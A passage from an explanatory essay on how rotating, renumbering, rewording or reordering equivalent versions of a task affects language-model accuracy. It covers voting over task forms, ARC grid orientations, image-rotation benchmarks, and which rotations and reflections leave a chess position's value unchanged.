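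Like the invented even and uneven models, real models with equal averages can differ in consistency. Faghih and colleagues found that the average MMLU scores of LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B were within 0.1 points of each other, but LLaMA-3 8B was more consistent. It was 10.0 points more likely to answer all of five randomly chosen wordings of a question correctly, and 9.3 points less likely to answer at least one correctly. The rotation-averaged score is therefore best read as an estimate of typical performance over the chosen forms, and it is more informative when reported with the scores for the individual forms.

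### Why repeating one form isn't enough

Self-consistency, a standard way to improve a model's answers, takes a vote over repeated attempts at the same prompt. Tahmasebi and Weber proved that repeated attempts, however many, can't in general replace voting over equivalent forms of the task.

Let *G* be the set of reversible changes and |*G*| their number. For a task *x*, let *F*(*g*) list the scores that the possible answers receive when the model sees form *g*, after alignment. The scores might be the share of attempts that end in each answer. The full average is

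$$q=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}F(g),$$

and the answer with the highest score in *q* wins. Starting from another form of the same task only changes the order of the terms, so the winner no longer depends on how the task was presented.

Suppose two models both answer yes half the time on the original form of a yes-or-no question. On every other form, the first always answers yes and the second always answers no, so their full averages give opposite answers. A researcher who samples only the original form gets answers from the same distribution for both models, however large the sample is. If the two models are equally likely, no method can use this sample to determine the full average's answer more reliably than a coin toss. Tahmasebi and Weber's proof uses such a pair and covers every procedure that queries only the original form, including those that decide when to stop based on the answers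 so far.

The theorem describes the worst case. Real models' answers to one form usually help predict their answers to the others, but the theorem doesn't measure how much. It also compares repetition with the full average, which may itself be wrong. Finding out whether new forms help in practice requires experiments.

### How many forms are enough

A 20-node graph, or network of 20 points, has far too many numberings for anyone to compute the full average. Tahmasebi and Weber proved that a random sample *S* of the changes approximates it. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

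$$\frac{\text{distance of the sample average from } q}{\text{distance of a single form from } q}\le\frac{8}{3}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|G|/\delta)}{|S|}}.$$

Both distances are root-mean-square values over all the forms the user might have started from. The ratio is 1 if sampling has achieved nothing and 0 if the sample average equals the full one. To keep the ratio below a chosen level, the number of sampled forms has to grow in proportion to log |*G*|. Going from 10 nodes to 20 multiplies the number of ways to number them by 670 billion, but with *δ* at 0.05 the bound requires a sample only 2.5 times as large.

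The accuracy of an opinion poll on one question hardly depends on the size of the country. In the same way, estimating one model's average vote on one task needs no logarithm. The logarithm appears because Tahmasebi and Weber wanted a stronger guarantee, in which a single sample of changes works at the same time for every model, every task with the same symmetry and every way of turning a model's attempts into scores.

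For some kinds of change, no smaller sample can give this stronger guarantee. Suppose a problem has two statements, each with two possible phrasings, so the problem has four forms. If the sample contains only one change, which rephrases the first statement, it can't detect a model whose answer depends only on the phrasing of the second. With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ forms, and any sample of fewer than *n* changes completely misses some pattern of sensitivity.

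The constants are far too conservative to use for planning. For a 20-node graph, the bound requires about 1,300 forms to guarantee a ratio of one half with 95% confidence. Tahmasebi and Weber measured the ratio for Qwen2.5-7B on graphs of 8 to 32 nodes and found it close to 1/√|*S*| at every size. At that rate, four forms are enough for a ratio of one half, and 16 forms give about a quarter. On a square board, it is easier to run all eight orientations than to use the theorem.

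### Three sources of error

A good approximation of the full average is only useful if the full average is right. Tahmasebi and Weber therefore bound the error rate of the sampled vote, *R*<sub>S</sub>, by a sum of three parts:

$$R_S\le R_G+P(\Delta\le t)+\frac{128}{9t^2}\,\frac{\log(|G|/\delta)}{|S|}\,E\,\|F-q\|^2.$$

*R*<sub>G</sub> is the error rate of the average over all the forms, so using more forms cannot reduce it.

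The second part counts near-ties, using the gap Δ between the two highest scores in the full average and a threshold *t*, which can be any positive value. If the full average favours yes by 51 to 49, a small sample may easily favour no, but this is unlikely if the full average favours yes by 80 to 20.

The last part is the error from running only some of the forms. It shrinks as |*S*| grows, and it is zero if the model's scores are the same on every form, since ‖*F* − *q*‖² measures how much the scores vary across forms. Raising the threshold makes this part smaller, but more tasks then count as close calls.

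The bound implies that new forms can help only where the model's answer depends on the form and the full average does better than a typical single form.

### Experiments with graphs

To test this, Tahmasebi and Weber gave models graphs written as lists of numbered nodes and the edges, or links, between them. They changed the form by renumbering the nodes and reordering the edges. The seven questions included how many edges the graph has, how many meet at a given node, and whether it contains a cycle, a path that returns to its starting point without reusing an edge. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

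Qwen2.5-7B counted the edges of 24-node graphs correctly 39% of the time in one pass. Voting over 64 attempts at one form raised accuracy to 89%, and voting over one attempt at each of 64 forms gave 99.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from voting over repeated attempts, which added 50 points, while varying the form added another 10.5. But repetition had levelled off by 64 attempts, and voting over only 16 forms gave 100%.

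In a related analysis of the same task, averaging and voting gave very different scores. The model answered each of a graph's 16 forms once, and its average accuracy was 38%. It solved 6% of the graphs in all 16 forms and 93% in at least one. The vote, which used a separate set of sampled answers, was right on 92% of the graphs. A vote can be right even when most answers are wrong, as long as the right count is more common than any other. That probably happened here because the wrong counts were scattered over many numbers.

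The next table gives some of the results with 16 calls per question. The last column gives the advantage, in percentage points, of 16 forms over 16 repeats of one form, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Model and task | One pass | 16 repeats | 16 forms | Advantage of new forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, edges, 24 nodes | 42% | 81% | 92% | +10.8 (3.8 to 18.4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, edges at a node, 24 nodes | 44% | 40% | 38% | −2.2 (−8.0 to 3.4) |
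| Llama-3.1-8B, edges, 16 nodes | 28% | 60% | 70% | +10.0 (2.3 to 18.3) |
| Phi-4-mini, edges, 16 nodes | 71% | 89% | 99% | +9.7 (5.5 to 14.0) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, edges, 16 nodes | 63% | 71% | 69% | −1.9 (−7.5 to 3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, edges at a node, 16 nodes | 83% | 85% | 94% | +9.0 (2.1 to 17.1) |

The tasks on which the vote helps differ from model to model. Of the 98 combinations of model, task and graph size, 24 showed a statistically significant gain from new forms and three a significant loss. Chance would produce two or three of each, so the gains as a group are clearly real. They are concentrated where the theory predicts. The mean advantage was 2.1 points in the 60 combinations where the model's answer changed with the form on most graphs and its single-pass accuracy was above 40%, and zero in the other 38. The average over all 98 is about 1.3 points, and the large gains on edge counting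 are among the best cases.

On edges in 24-node graphs, 16 attempts at one form scored 81.7%, four attempts at each of four forms scored 91.2%, and one attempt at each of 16 forms scored 93.0%. Using a new form for every call was best, as it is for estimating an average, but four forms gave most of the benefit.

### Deduction and multiple choice

The advantage was larger on a task without graphs. Tahmasebi and Weber gave Qwen2.5-7B a list of height comparisons and asked who was tallest. They reordered the statements and swapped equivalent phrasings such as "A is taller than B" and "B is shorter than A". Ten statements about 11 people can be written in about 3.7 billion forms. The model found the tallest person 51% of the time in one pass, 79% with 16 repeats of one form and 99% with 16 different forms.

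When the problems instead asked for someone such as the fourth-tallest of the 11 people, the model scored 21% in one pass, 33% with repeats and 32% with new forms. Its answer changed across the forms on all of these problems, so sensitivity to form is not enough for a vote to work. The right answer also has to be more common than any particular wrong one.

The multiple-choice experiment shows why alignment is necessary. It used 500 four-option science questions from ARC-Challenge, which is unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.8% with the options in their original order. A vote over 16 orderings scored 94.6% when Tahmasebi and Weber translated each letter back to the option it stood for, and 24.4% when they counted the letters as written. Even a perfect model would score about 25% without alignment, because reordering spreads the correct option evenly over the four letters.

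Reordering itself gave a modest benefit. One attempt at each of four orderings scored 93.4%, which is 1.2 points higher than the 92.2% from a vote over three attempts at the original order, a nearly equal number of attempts.

### When every form shares the same bias

All three significant losses came from cycle detection on 8-node graphs. Half of the graphs contained a cycle. On the other half, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly answered yes in 62% of cases across the different forms. Voting makes this kind of bias worse. If each of 16 answers independently has a 62% chance of being yes, the majority will be yes about 83% of the time.

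The model's overall accuracy fell from 76% in one pass to 69% with 16 repeats and 65% with 16 forms. New forms lowered accuracy more than repeats did, probably because they better represent the model's general behaviour, which is more biased than its single answers to the starting forms, 48% of which were yes. If a model is biased, its average over all forms is biased too, so approximating that average more closely does not improve accuracy.

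Phi-4-mini had a different pattern on the same task. It scored 68% when asked once, 76% when voting over new forms, and 83% when asked the same question 16 times.

The vote score alone can't reveal this problem, because a shared bias looks like agreement. Detecting it requires checking the votes against known answers, ideally separately for the yes and no cases. A rotation-averaged score would also count these errors but would not amplify them.

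### Rewording compared with repetition

The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) provides some evidence on stronger models. It compares voting over paraphrases with voting over repeats on 400 questions from each of six benchmarks, mainly using Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest model in its family.

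Paraphrases raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points over a single call, and repeats raised it by 0.9. Paraphrases did better than repeats on five of the six benchmarks. But the two methods did not always use the same number of answers, because Kozodoi and colleagues let each use whichever of two, four or six had worked best on a separate sample. On MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test where paraphrases had one of their largest leads, six paraphrases were compared with two repeats. On a set of mathematics problems, repeats nearly caught up when both methods used ten answers.

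More disagreement among the answers did not mean a better vote. With four variants of each question, the answers disagreed on 22.8% of questions when the variants were repeats, 27.4% when they were paraphrases and 37.8% when they contained random typing errors, but voting across the versions with typing errors gained only 1.2 points. Rotating images by up to three degrees, along with small changes in brightness and contrast, beat repeats by half a point, or about two questions out of 400.

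Paraphrases are also less exact than rotations. One of the original questions read only "Tariffs and quotas", followed by four options, one about prices and three about the amount sold. A paraphrase turned this into a question about their typical effect "on domestic sales", which nearly rules out the option about prices. Some of the gain from paraphrasing may therefore come from clearer questions. Tahmasebi and Weber found the opposite problem when they had a model reword their graphs. About a third of its descriptions of 24-node graphs failed a check that the edges were unchanged. Even after they discarded those, voting over the rest gave the correct edge count for 87% of graphs, compared with 100% for exact renumberings of the same graphs.

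Rewording a question exposes behaviour that repeating it misses, whatever the effect on accuracy. Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Different wordings produced more disagreement in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Five attempts at one wording therefore tend to underestimate how often at least one of five attempts can succeed when the wording varies, and to overestimate how often all five will.

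The benefit of voting over paraphrases seems to shrink as models improve. On MMMLU, voting raised Claude 4.5 Haiku from 79.75% to 82.5%, Sonnet from 85.5% to 87.5%, and Opus, the strongest of the three, from 88.25% to 88.5%. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this to the smaller room for improvement, but that explains only part of it, because voting also removed a smaller share of Opus's errors, about 2% compared with about 14% for both Haiku and Sonnet. The 2% figure is very uncertain, since Opus gained only one question out of 400, but it is consistent with Opus making mostly the same errors whatever the wording of the question.

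## Rotated, reflected and transposed grid puzzles

Writing a grid row by row puts horizontal neighbours next to each other in the text and vertical neighbours a full row apart. In a 10-by-10 grid with one symbol per cell and a line break after each row, a cell's right-hand neighbour comes one symbol later in the text, and the neighbour below comes 11 symbols later, counting the line break as a symbol.

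Transposing the grid flips it over the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which moves that cell to position 11*c* + *r*. Suppose a vertical bar fills column 3 from row 2 to row 5. Its four cells are at positions 25, 36, 47 and 58, each in a separate line that reads 0001000000. After transposition the bar is horizontal, and its cells are at positions 35 to 38, all in one line that reads 0011110000. The next table gives the distance in the text between neighbouring cells in four of the eight orientations.

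| Neighbours in the original grid | Original | Transposed | 90° clockwise | Mirrored left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 1 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| One above the other | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Diagonal, down to the right | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Diagonal, down to the left | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

Four of a grid's eight orientations keep rows as rows (the original, the half turn and the two mirror images), and the other four turn rows into columns (the two quarter turns and the two diagonal flips). If distance in the text were the only source of difficulty, a model would score about the same on all orientations within each group, but its scores could differ greatly between the groups.

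A language model can relate any two symbols in its input, however far apart, but it has to find the right ones. When a grid is written row by row, the cell to the right is always the next symbol, but the distance to the cell below depends on the width of the grid. Columns are probably harder partly because ordinary prose gives a model little practice at counting off a fixed number of symbols.

### Early results with GPT-4

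The clearest early test came from Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. They used 50 ARC-like tasks of each of three types, called Fill, Move and Pile. The tasks had clearly horizontal or vertical objects, and the researchers rotated each task by 90 degrees to get a version in the other orientation. GPT-4 solved 90 of the 150 horizontal versions and one of the 150 vertical ones.

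Xu and colleagues then replaced the grids with lists of objects. A separate program, ARGA, found and described the objects in each grid, and GPT-4 worked from the descriptions.

| Tasks solved by GPT-4, out of 50 | Grid, horizontal | Grid, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

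The form gap on Fill fell from 90 percentage points to −2. GPT-4 could evidently work out the filling rule in either direction once it was given the objects, so a failure to understand filling does not explain its errors on the vertical grids. Xu and colleagues conclude that the root cause was its difficulty recognising an object whose cells are scattered through the text.

That explanation fits the gap well, but the object lists did more than remove it. Xu and colleagues also built a set of tasks in which every grid is a single row, so no object is split between lines. GPT-4 still solved only 12 of 50 tasks that required moving a block by three cells, and object lists raised this to 49. These grids have no vertical neighbours to find, so the lists must have helped in some other way, perhaps by sparing the model from counting repeated symbols. ARGA also divided the grid in whichever way best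 suited the solution, which left GPT-4 less to work out about which features mattered.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee used the same weakness to raise scores on ARC itself. They gave each model every task in three forms: as written, transposed, and rotated by 90 degrees. ARC's rules at the time allowed three guesses, and a task counted as solved if any guess was right. GPT-4 went from solving 59 of the 400 easier tasks to solving 85, and from 15 to 32 of the 400 harder ones. LLaMA-65B, the largest of the four open models tested, went from 18 to 37 on the easier tasks and from 5 to 13 on the harder ones.

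These gains are an upper limit on the effect of orientation, because they compare one guess with three, and Bober-Irizar and Banerjee don't report results for three guesses at the original version. Still, both added versions swap rows with columns, which should help with tasks like the vertical ones that GPT-4 could not solve.

### Orientations in training, guessing and checking

Later ARC solvers used different orientations of the puzzles at every stage. *Boosting Performance on ARC is a Matter of Perspective* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) describes the best documented example, a system that solved 71.6% of the 400 public evaluation tasks with a model of only 8 billion parameters. This was then the highest score for any system with public weights, though OpenAI's o3 had reached 82.8%.

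1. *Initial training.* Franzen and colleagues trained the model on new examples of the 400 public training tasks. They presented these in all eight orientations, with the colours swapped and the example pairs reordered.
2. *Training on the puzzle itself.* Before attempting a puzzle, the model trained for 64 more steps on that puzzle's own examples. Three pairs of grids are very little data, but transforming them yields many different texts that follow the same rule.
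3. *Guessing.* The model attempted 16 versions of the puzzle, two for each orientation, with different colours and example orders. The system mapped every answer back to the original form and merged duplicates.
4. *Checking.* The system rewrote each candidate answer to fit all 16 versions, and the model calculated how probable it was in each. The two candidates with the highest combined scores became the system's two guesses.

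The combined score is a product. With *s* for a candidate, *p* for the puzzle, φ<sub>j</sub> for the *j*th change and *P̂* for the model's probability,

$$\text{score}(s)=\prod_j \hat P\big(\phi_j(s)\mid \phi_j(p)\big).$$

Multiplying an answer's probabilities across orientations penalises an answer that is unlikely in even one of them. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.70 in one orientation and 0.01 in another, while the right answer has 0.25 in both. The wrong answer has the higher average, 0.355 to 0.25, but the right answer has the higher product, 0.0625 to 0.007. This matters because a grid that seems to continue naturally row by row may seem much less natural column by column.

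Franzen and colleagues also give a theorem in support of this method. Let *P̂*<sub>j</sub> be the model's distribution over answers in version *j*, mapped back to the original, and let *P̄* be their geometric mean, rescaled by a constant *Z* so that its probabilities add up to one. Ranking answers by *P̄* gives the same order as ranking them by the product. If *P* is the true distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, then for *m* versions

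$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\bar P)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P_j)+\log Z .$$

*Z* is never more than 1, so log *Z* is zero or negative, and *P̄* is at least as close to the truth as the versions are on average. The improvement is zero if the versions all agree and grows as they disagree more. The theorem doesn't guarantee a better result than the best single version, and being closer to the true distribution doesn't always lead to the right answer.

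The next table shows the share of tasks solved with two guesses as Franzen and colleagues added each part of their method. The last part replaced random sampling with a search for every answer that had a probability above 9% in at least one version of the task.

| System | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| + training on the puzzle's examples | 40.9% | 44.5% |
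| + guesses from 16 versions | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| + checking in 16 versions | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| + search for all likely answers | 61.4% | 71.6% |

No figure in the table isolates the effect of orientation. In the third row, the step that raised the larger model's score by 18 points also increased the number of attempts from two to 16, and the versions differed in colour and example order as well as orientation. The systems in the first two rows had already trained on rotated examples.

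The evidence for checking is cleaner, because Franzen and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the same candidates. Choosing the candidate with the highest probability in any one version solved 63.5% of tasks. Choosing by the average probability across versions solved 66.6%, by the lowest probability 68.8%, and by the product of the probabilities 71.6%. The right answer was among the candidates for 76.0% of tasks, so choosing by the product selected it in about 94% of those tasks. A search with a much lower threshold found the right answer for 83.5% of tasks, but the final score rose only to 71.8%, since each task now had about 85 candidates, up from nine.

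### Other ways to write a grid

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that every cell is one token. When a tokeniser merges symbols from neighbouring cells, two rows with the same number of cells can have different numbers of tokens, so a cell is no longer a fixed number of tokens from the cell below it.

*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on six kinds of logic puzzle, with 150 puzzles of each kind. In Bridges, for example, the solver connects numbered islands, and in Galaxies the solver divides a grid into regions that look the same after a half turn. The original puzzles were drawn with text characters. The alternative versions replaced each cell with a number and put commas between the cells, which lined the tokens up much more evenly. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

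| Puzzle | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | +17.3 | +12.0 | +37.3 |
| Galaxies | +28.0 | +15.3 | +32.0 |
| Loopy | +7.3 | +12.0 | +7.3 |
| Flow Free | +5.3 | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| Pattern | −8.7 | −22.0 | +3.3 |
| Undead | −26.0 | −8.7 | −6.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash's score on Bridges rose from 58% to 95% with the same puzzles and rules, so the 58% was a poor guide to whether the model could solve a Bridges puzzle. But the losses on Pattern and Undead show that alignment is not the only factor. Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences between tokenisers and between the formats in the models' training data. The number codes may also have given the models something extra to decode. In Undead, the solver places different monsters among mirrors, and a number is a less natural symbol for a monster than for a Bridges island, which already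 has a number on it.

Mazes allow a more drastic change of format, from a grid to a list of connections. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same mazes in both formats, with 50 mazes of each size. The list, called an adjacency list, names every pair of connected cells by their coordinates. The grid uses # for a wall and a full stop for an open path. The researchers call the grids "visual", but the models received them as text.

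When prompted to think step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86%, 78% and 80% of 5×5, 6×6 and 7×7 mazes when they were presented as lists, but only 34%, 28% and 16% when they were presented as grids. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat had similar gaps. GPT-5-mini had almost no gap on the two smaller sizes, but only because it did badly with both forms, solving about 30% of the mazes in each.

The gap also depended on the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked only for the path, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 8% of the 5×5 mazes presented as lists and 34% of those presented as grids, the reverse of the pattern above. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy on lists by 78 percentage points but didn't change its accuracy on grids. The extra reasoning apparently helped only when the connections were explicit.

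Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack a robust internal model of space and rely on methods tied to one format. The results fit that view, but another explanation is possible. The list contains the connections that a solver must first extract from the grid, and it uses the same coordinates as the answer. A model that was good at searching a maze but poor at turning rows of characters into coordinates would have a large form gap even if it used the same search method in both cases.

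### Perception or reasoning

Days after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, anokas argued in the blog post *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* that this kind of difficulty explained much of the history of ARC. anokas sorted tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks and struggled above 512 cells, while o3 could handle perhaps 4,096. Most ARC tasks cluster around 1,024 cells, so a model that learns to handle tasks of that size can suddenly solve a large share of the benchmark. People's success on the same tasks hardly depended on size. If larger tasks don't require harder reasoning, the models must have been failing at something other than reasoning.

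anokas duplicated every row and column of the grids in 39 tasks that o1-mini had solved at the first attempt. This doubling is reversible and keeps the rule recognisable, so the enlarged tasks are close to equivalent to the originals. o1-mini solved only eight of the enlarged tasks.

Some of that loss could be luck, since o1-mini doesn't give the same answer every time. But the post's 39 tasks came from 57 that o1-mini had solved in an earlier test by the ARC team, so repeating tasks at their original size preserved about 68% of the successes, while enlarging them preserved 21%. These percentages are rough because there are so few tasks, but the difference is much too large to be only luck.

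Some of these failures may come from writing the answer rather than from perceiving the puzzle. An enlarged answer has four times as many cells, and ARC gives no credit for a grid with even one mistake. A model that copies each cell correctly 99.9% of the time will get a whole 10-by-10 answer right 90% of the time but a 20-by-20 answer only 67% of the time. It could read both puzzles equally well and still score lower on the larger one. In several of o3's failures, anokas noticed that the model seemed to have the right idea but wrote the answer incorrectly, skipping a row or producing a grid of the wrong size.

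If the argument is right, ARC understated how well earlier models could reason and overstated the jump to o3. But anokas also raises the objection that the defect may be in the model rather than the benchmark, since a general intelligence should cope with a long list of digits. ARC's design supports this objection. Xu and colleagues explain that Chollet counts dividing a grid into objects among the basic abilities the test covers, so a solver that can't find a vertical bar lacks an ability ARC was designed to measure.

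However, people take the test by looking at coloured pictures, and nobody knows how well they would do with 1,000 digits in a single line. The post repeats a comparison between giving a language model two-dimensional puzzles and giving people four-dimensional ones. The disagreement is partly about what the score is for. If it is meant to show whether a system can solve grid puzzles, every failure should count, including misread columns. But if it is meant to show whether a model can infer abstract rules, there is good reason to discount failures that disappear when the same puzzle is presented in another form.

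Some failures, but not most, seem to disappear when GPT-4 is given lists of objects instead of grids. The lists raised the number of tasks it solved from 13 to 23 on a set of 50 easy ARC tasks, but only from 81 to 97 on the full training set of 400. They may have described many of those 400 tasks badly, since Xu and colleagues chose the 50 easy ones from tasks that ARGA could already solve. Even on the easy tasks, GPT-4 failed more than half the time with the lists. The lists did improve its explanations. Only three of its 13 correct answers from grids came with correct reasoning, compared with 20 of the 23 from lists.

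The tool experiments in *TopoBench* separate reading from reasoning more directly. Maniparambil and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2 on the hardest Bridges puzzles with and without an outside program that kept track of the board. On request, the program reported facts such as how many bridges each island still needed and which islands were already connected, but it didn't suggest moves. The model solved 40% of puzzles without the program, 46% with a basic version and 50% with the full version. When the basic version also included a tool that redrew the board as text, the score fell to 42%.

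Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is extracting constraints from the grid rather than reasoning about them. The direction of the results supports this, but the improvement from 40% to 50% amounts to only five of the 50 puzzles. Half of the puzzles also remained unsolved when the model could look up the constraints at any time.

Another of their experiments shows that mistakes made after reading the board also matter. They gave the model the first part of a solution, sometimes with an error inserted, and asked it to continue. Starting it down a wrong path reduced its accuracy on Bridges by 20.8 points, and inserting a move that broke a rule reduced it by 10.6. A model can therefore read the board perfectly and still follow a wrong path without noticing. Difficulty reading the board is a good explanation for large gaps between orientations of the same puzzle, but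 it doesn't explain all the failures on any one orientation.

### Whether images remove the problem

Presenting the grids as images didn't solve the problem in 2023, even though a cell's vertical neighbour is as close as its horizontal one in a picture. Xu and colleagues showed their 50 easy ARC tasks to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, and it solved two.

Newer models have done better with images, but images don't reliably help them. When Maniparambil and colleagues added a picture to the text version of each puzzle, Gemini 3 Flash gained 7.3 points on Bridges and 6.7 on Pattern, while GPT-5 Mini lost 18 points on Pattern. The picture made no real difference to either model on Galaxies, where aligning the text had helped a lot.

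Image models also have trouble with orientation. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models photographs rotated anticlockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked them to identify the angle. The table gives accuracy on a set of 50 photographs, each shown at all four angles. Random guessing would score 25%.

| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° | Mean of 90° and 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
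| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% | 50% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% | 43% |

The last column suggests that the models can tell when a photograph is on its side but not which way it has been turned. A model that recognised every sideways photograph but guessed the direction would average 50% over the two quarter turns, and all four models score at or just below that. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether an image had been turned clockwise or anticlockwise, it answered "anticlockwise" about 85% of the time, whichever way the image had been turned.

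Training did not fix this. Niu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 other photographs in different orientations. Its accuracy on upside-down images rose from near zero to about 80%, but its accuracy on the two quarter turns oscillated, one rising as the other fell.

An aligned vote worked much better. Niu and colleagues rotated each photograph by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked for the orientation of each copy, subtracted the added rotation from each answer and took a vote among the results. One copy is always upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o recognises both well. The vote raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 270° images from 21% to 86%, and its accuracy was at least 80% in every position. The method takes four calls per photograph and relies on knowing that the image has only four possible orientations.

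*RotBench* tests whether a model can identify an image's rotation, not whether it can solve a problem in the rotated image. An ARC grid has no natural upright orientation, so a solver doesn't need to identify its rotation. The results are more relevant to tasks whose answers include directions, because a model that confuses clockwise with anticlockwise may also confuse left with right.

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested an ability closer to the one a rotated puzzle requires. They showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the true matches between photographs, 85% between sketches of objects, and 70% between handwritten characters from 50 scripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 85%, 73% and 55%. Several smaller models answered "no" to nearly everything. Qwen3-VL-8B, for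 instance, recognised 2% of the rotated characters and rejected almost all the pairs that didn't match, so its overall accuracy was 51%.

Qiu and colleagues argue that models match photographs by recognising what is in them, without comparing shapes. Two photographs of the same dog share colours and textures at any angle, but an unfamiliar character has only its shape. The photographs were rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the characters by 10 to 90 degrees, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Familiarity with the symbols also doesn't fully explain the results. GPT-5.2 recognised only 53% of rotated letters in Times New Roman and 39% of rotated handwritten English letters, compared with 70% across the 50 scripts.

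A grid puzzle is probably more like the characters than the photographs, since its colours and shapes don't depict anything familiar. Presenting the puzzle as an image removes the difference between rows and columns that text creates, but the model still has to compare shapes accurately. These results suggest that models were much worse at this than at recognising objects.

### The current standings

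Most of the orientation results above come from models that newer ones have far surpassed. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in 2026, up from a winning score of 24.03% the year before. The newest edition, ARC-AGI-3, replaces fixed grids with small interactive games that have no stated rules. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a different connection, called a provider adapter, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report.

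A difference of 37 points between set-ups shows that how a task is given to a model can still matter a great deal. But the software around the model can also affect what it remembers from one step to the next, so this difference isn't a form gap. None of these scores comes from a comparison of orientations, so they don't show how much of GPT-4's trouble with columns remains. In 2024, anokas expected the benefit of presenting grids in column order to shrink in models that reason before they answer. That seems likely, since such a model can copy out a column before working on it.

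High scores on ARC don't show whether the underlying model still has a form gap, because some of the best systems no longer depend on reading the grid in one pass. In Frieder's system, several agents write and test programs that transform the grids, then pass the results to another agent for revision. A program can read a column as easily as a row. The agents still have to work out the rule, but they can use code to search for objects and to write the answer without skipping a row. To test for a form gap, a researcher would have to give the underlying model the same grids in row and column order without letting it run code.

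## Rotated and mirrored chess positions

A rotated or mirrored chess position may not be equivalent to the original if it has pawns or allows castling. Pawns advance in only one direction, and castling, a joint move of the king and a rook, is legal only when both are on their starting squares.

### Which changes preserve a position's value

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that orientation matters in chess only because of pawns and castling. The other pieces move the same way in every direction. If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, any rotation or reflection turns each legal move into a legal move on the new board, and each checkmate into a checkmate.

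It follows that the value of the position stays the same. Let *V*(*P*) be the result of position *P* with perfect play, with 1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. White picks the move that leads to the highest value and Black the move that leads to the lowest:

$$V(P)=\max_{P'}V(P')\ \text{(White to move)},\qquad V(P)=\min_{P'}V(P')\ \text{(Black to move)},$$

where *P′* runs over the positions reachable in one move. Finished games keep their results when the board turns, so positions one move from the end keep their values, then positions two moves from the end, and so on back to *P*.

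Mirroring the board left to right also gives an equivalent position when there are pawns, because they still advance in the same direction, but not when either side still has castling rights. The king starts in the fifth column, and the mirror puts it in the fourth, where the rules don't allow castling.

Swapping the colours turns any chess position into an equivalent one. White's pieces become Black's and vice versa, the board flips top to bottom so that the pawns still advance the right way, and the turn and any castling rights pass to the other player. White now has the prospects that Black had, so the position's value for White changes sign.

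| Change | Condition | Value for White |
|---|---|---|
| Any rotation or reflection | no pawns, no castling rights | same |
| Left-right mirroring | no castling rights | same |
| Colour swap with a top-to-bottom flip | none | sign reversed |

Language models usually receive a position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN). It lists the board row by row from the top, with capital letters for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The side to move, the castling rights and a few counters follow. Here is a position with White to move, before and after a half turn:

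```
Original             Rotated 180 degrees
. . . . . . k .      . . . . . . . R
. . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . K .      . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .      . K . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . .
R . . . . . . .      . k . . . . . .
```

6k1/8/6K1/8/8/8/8/R7 w - - 0 1
7R/8/8/8/8/1K6/8/1k6 w - - 0 1
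```

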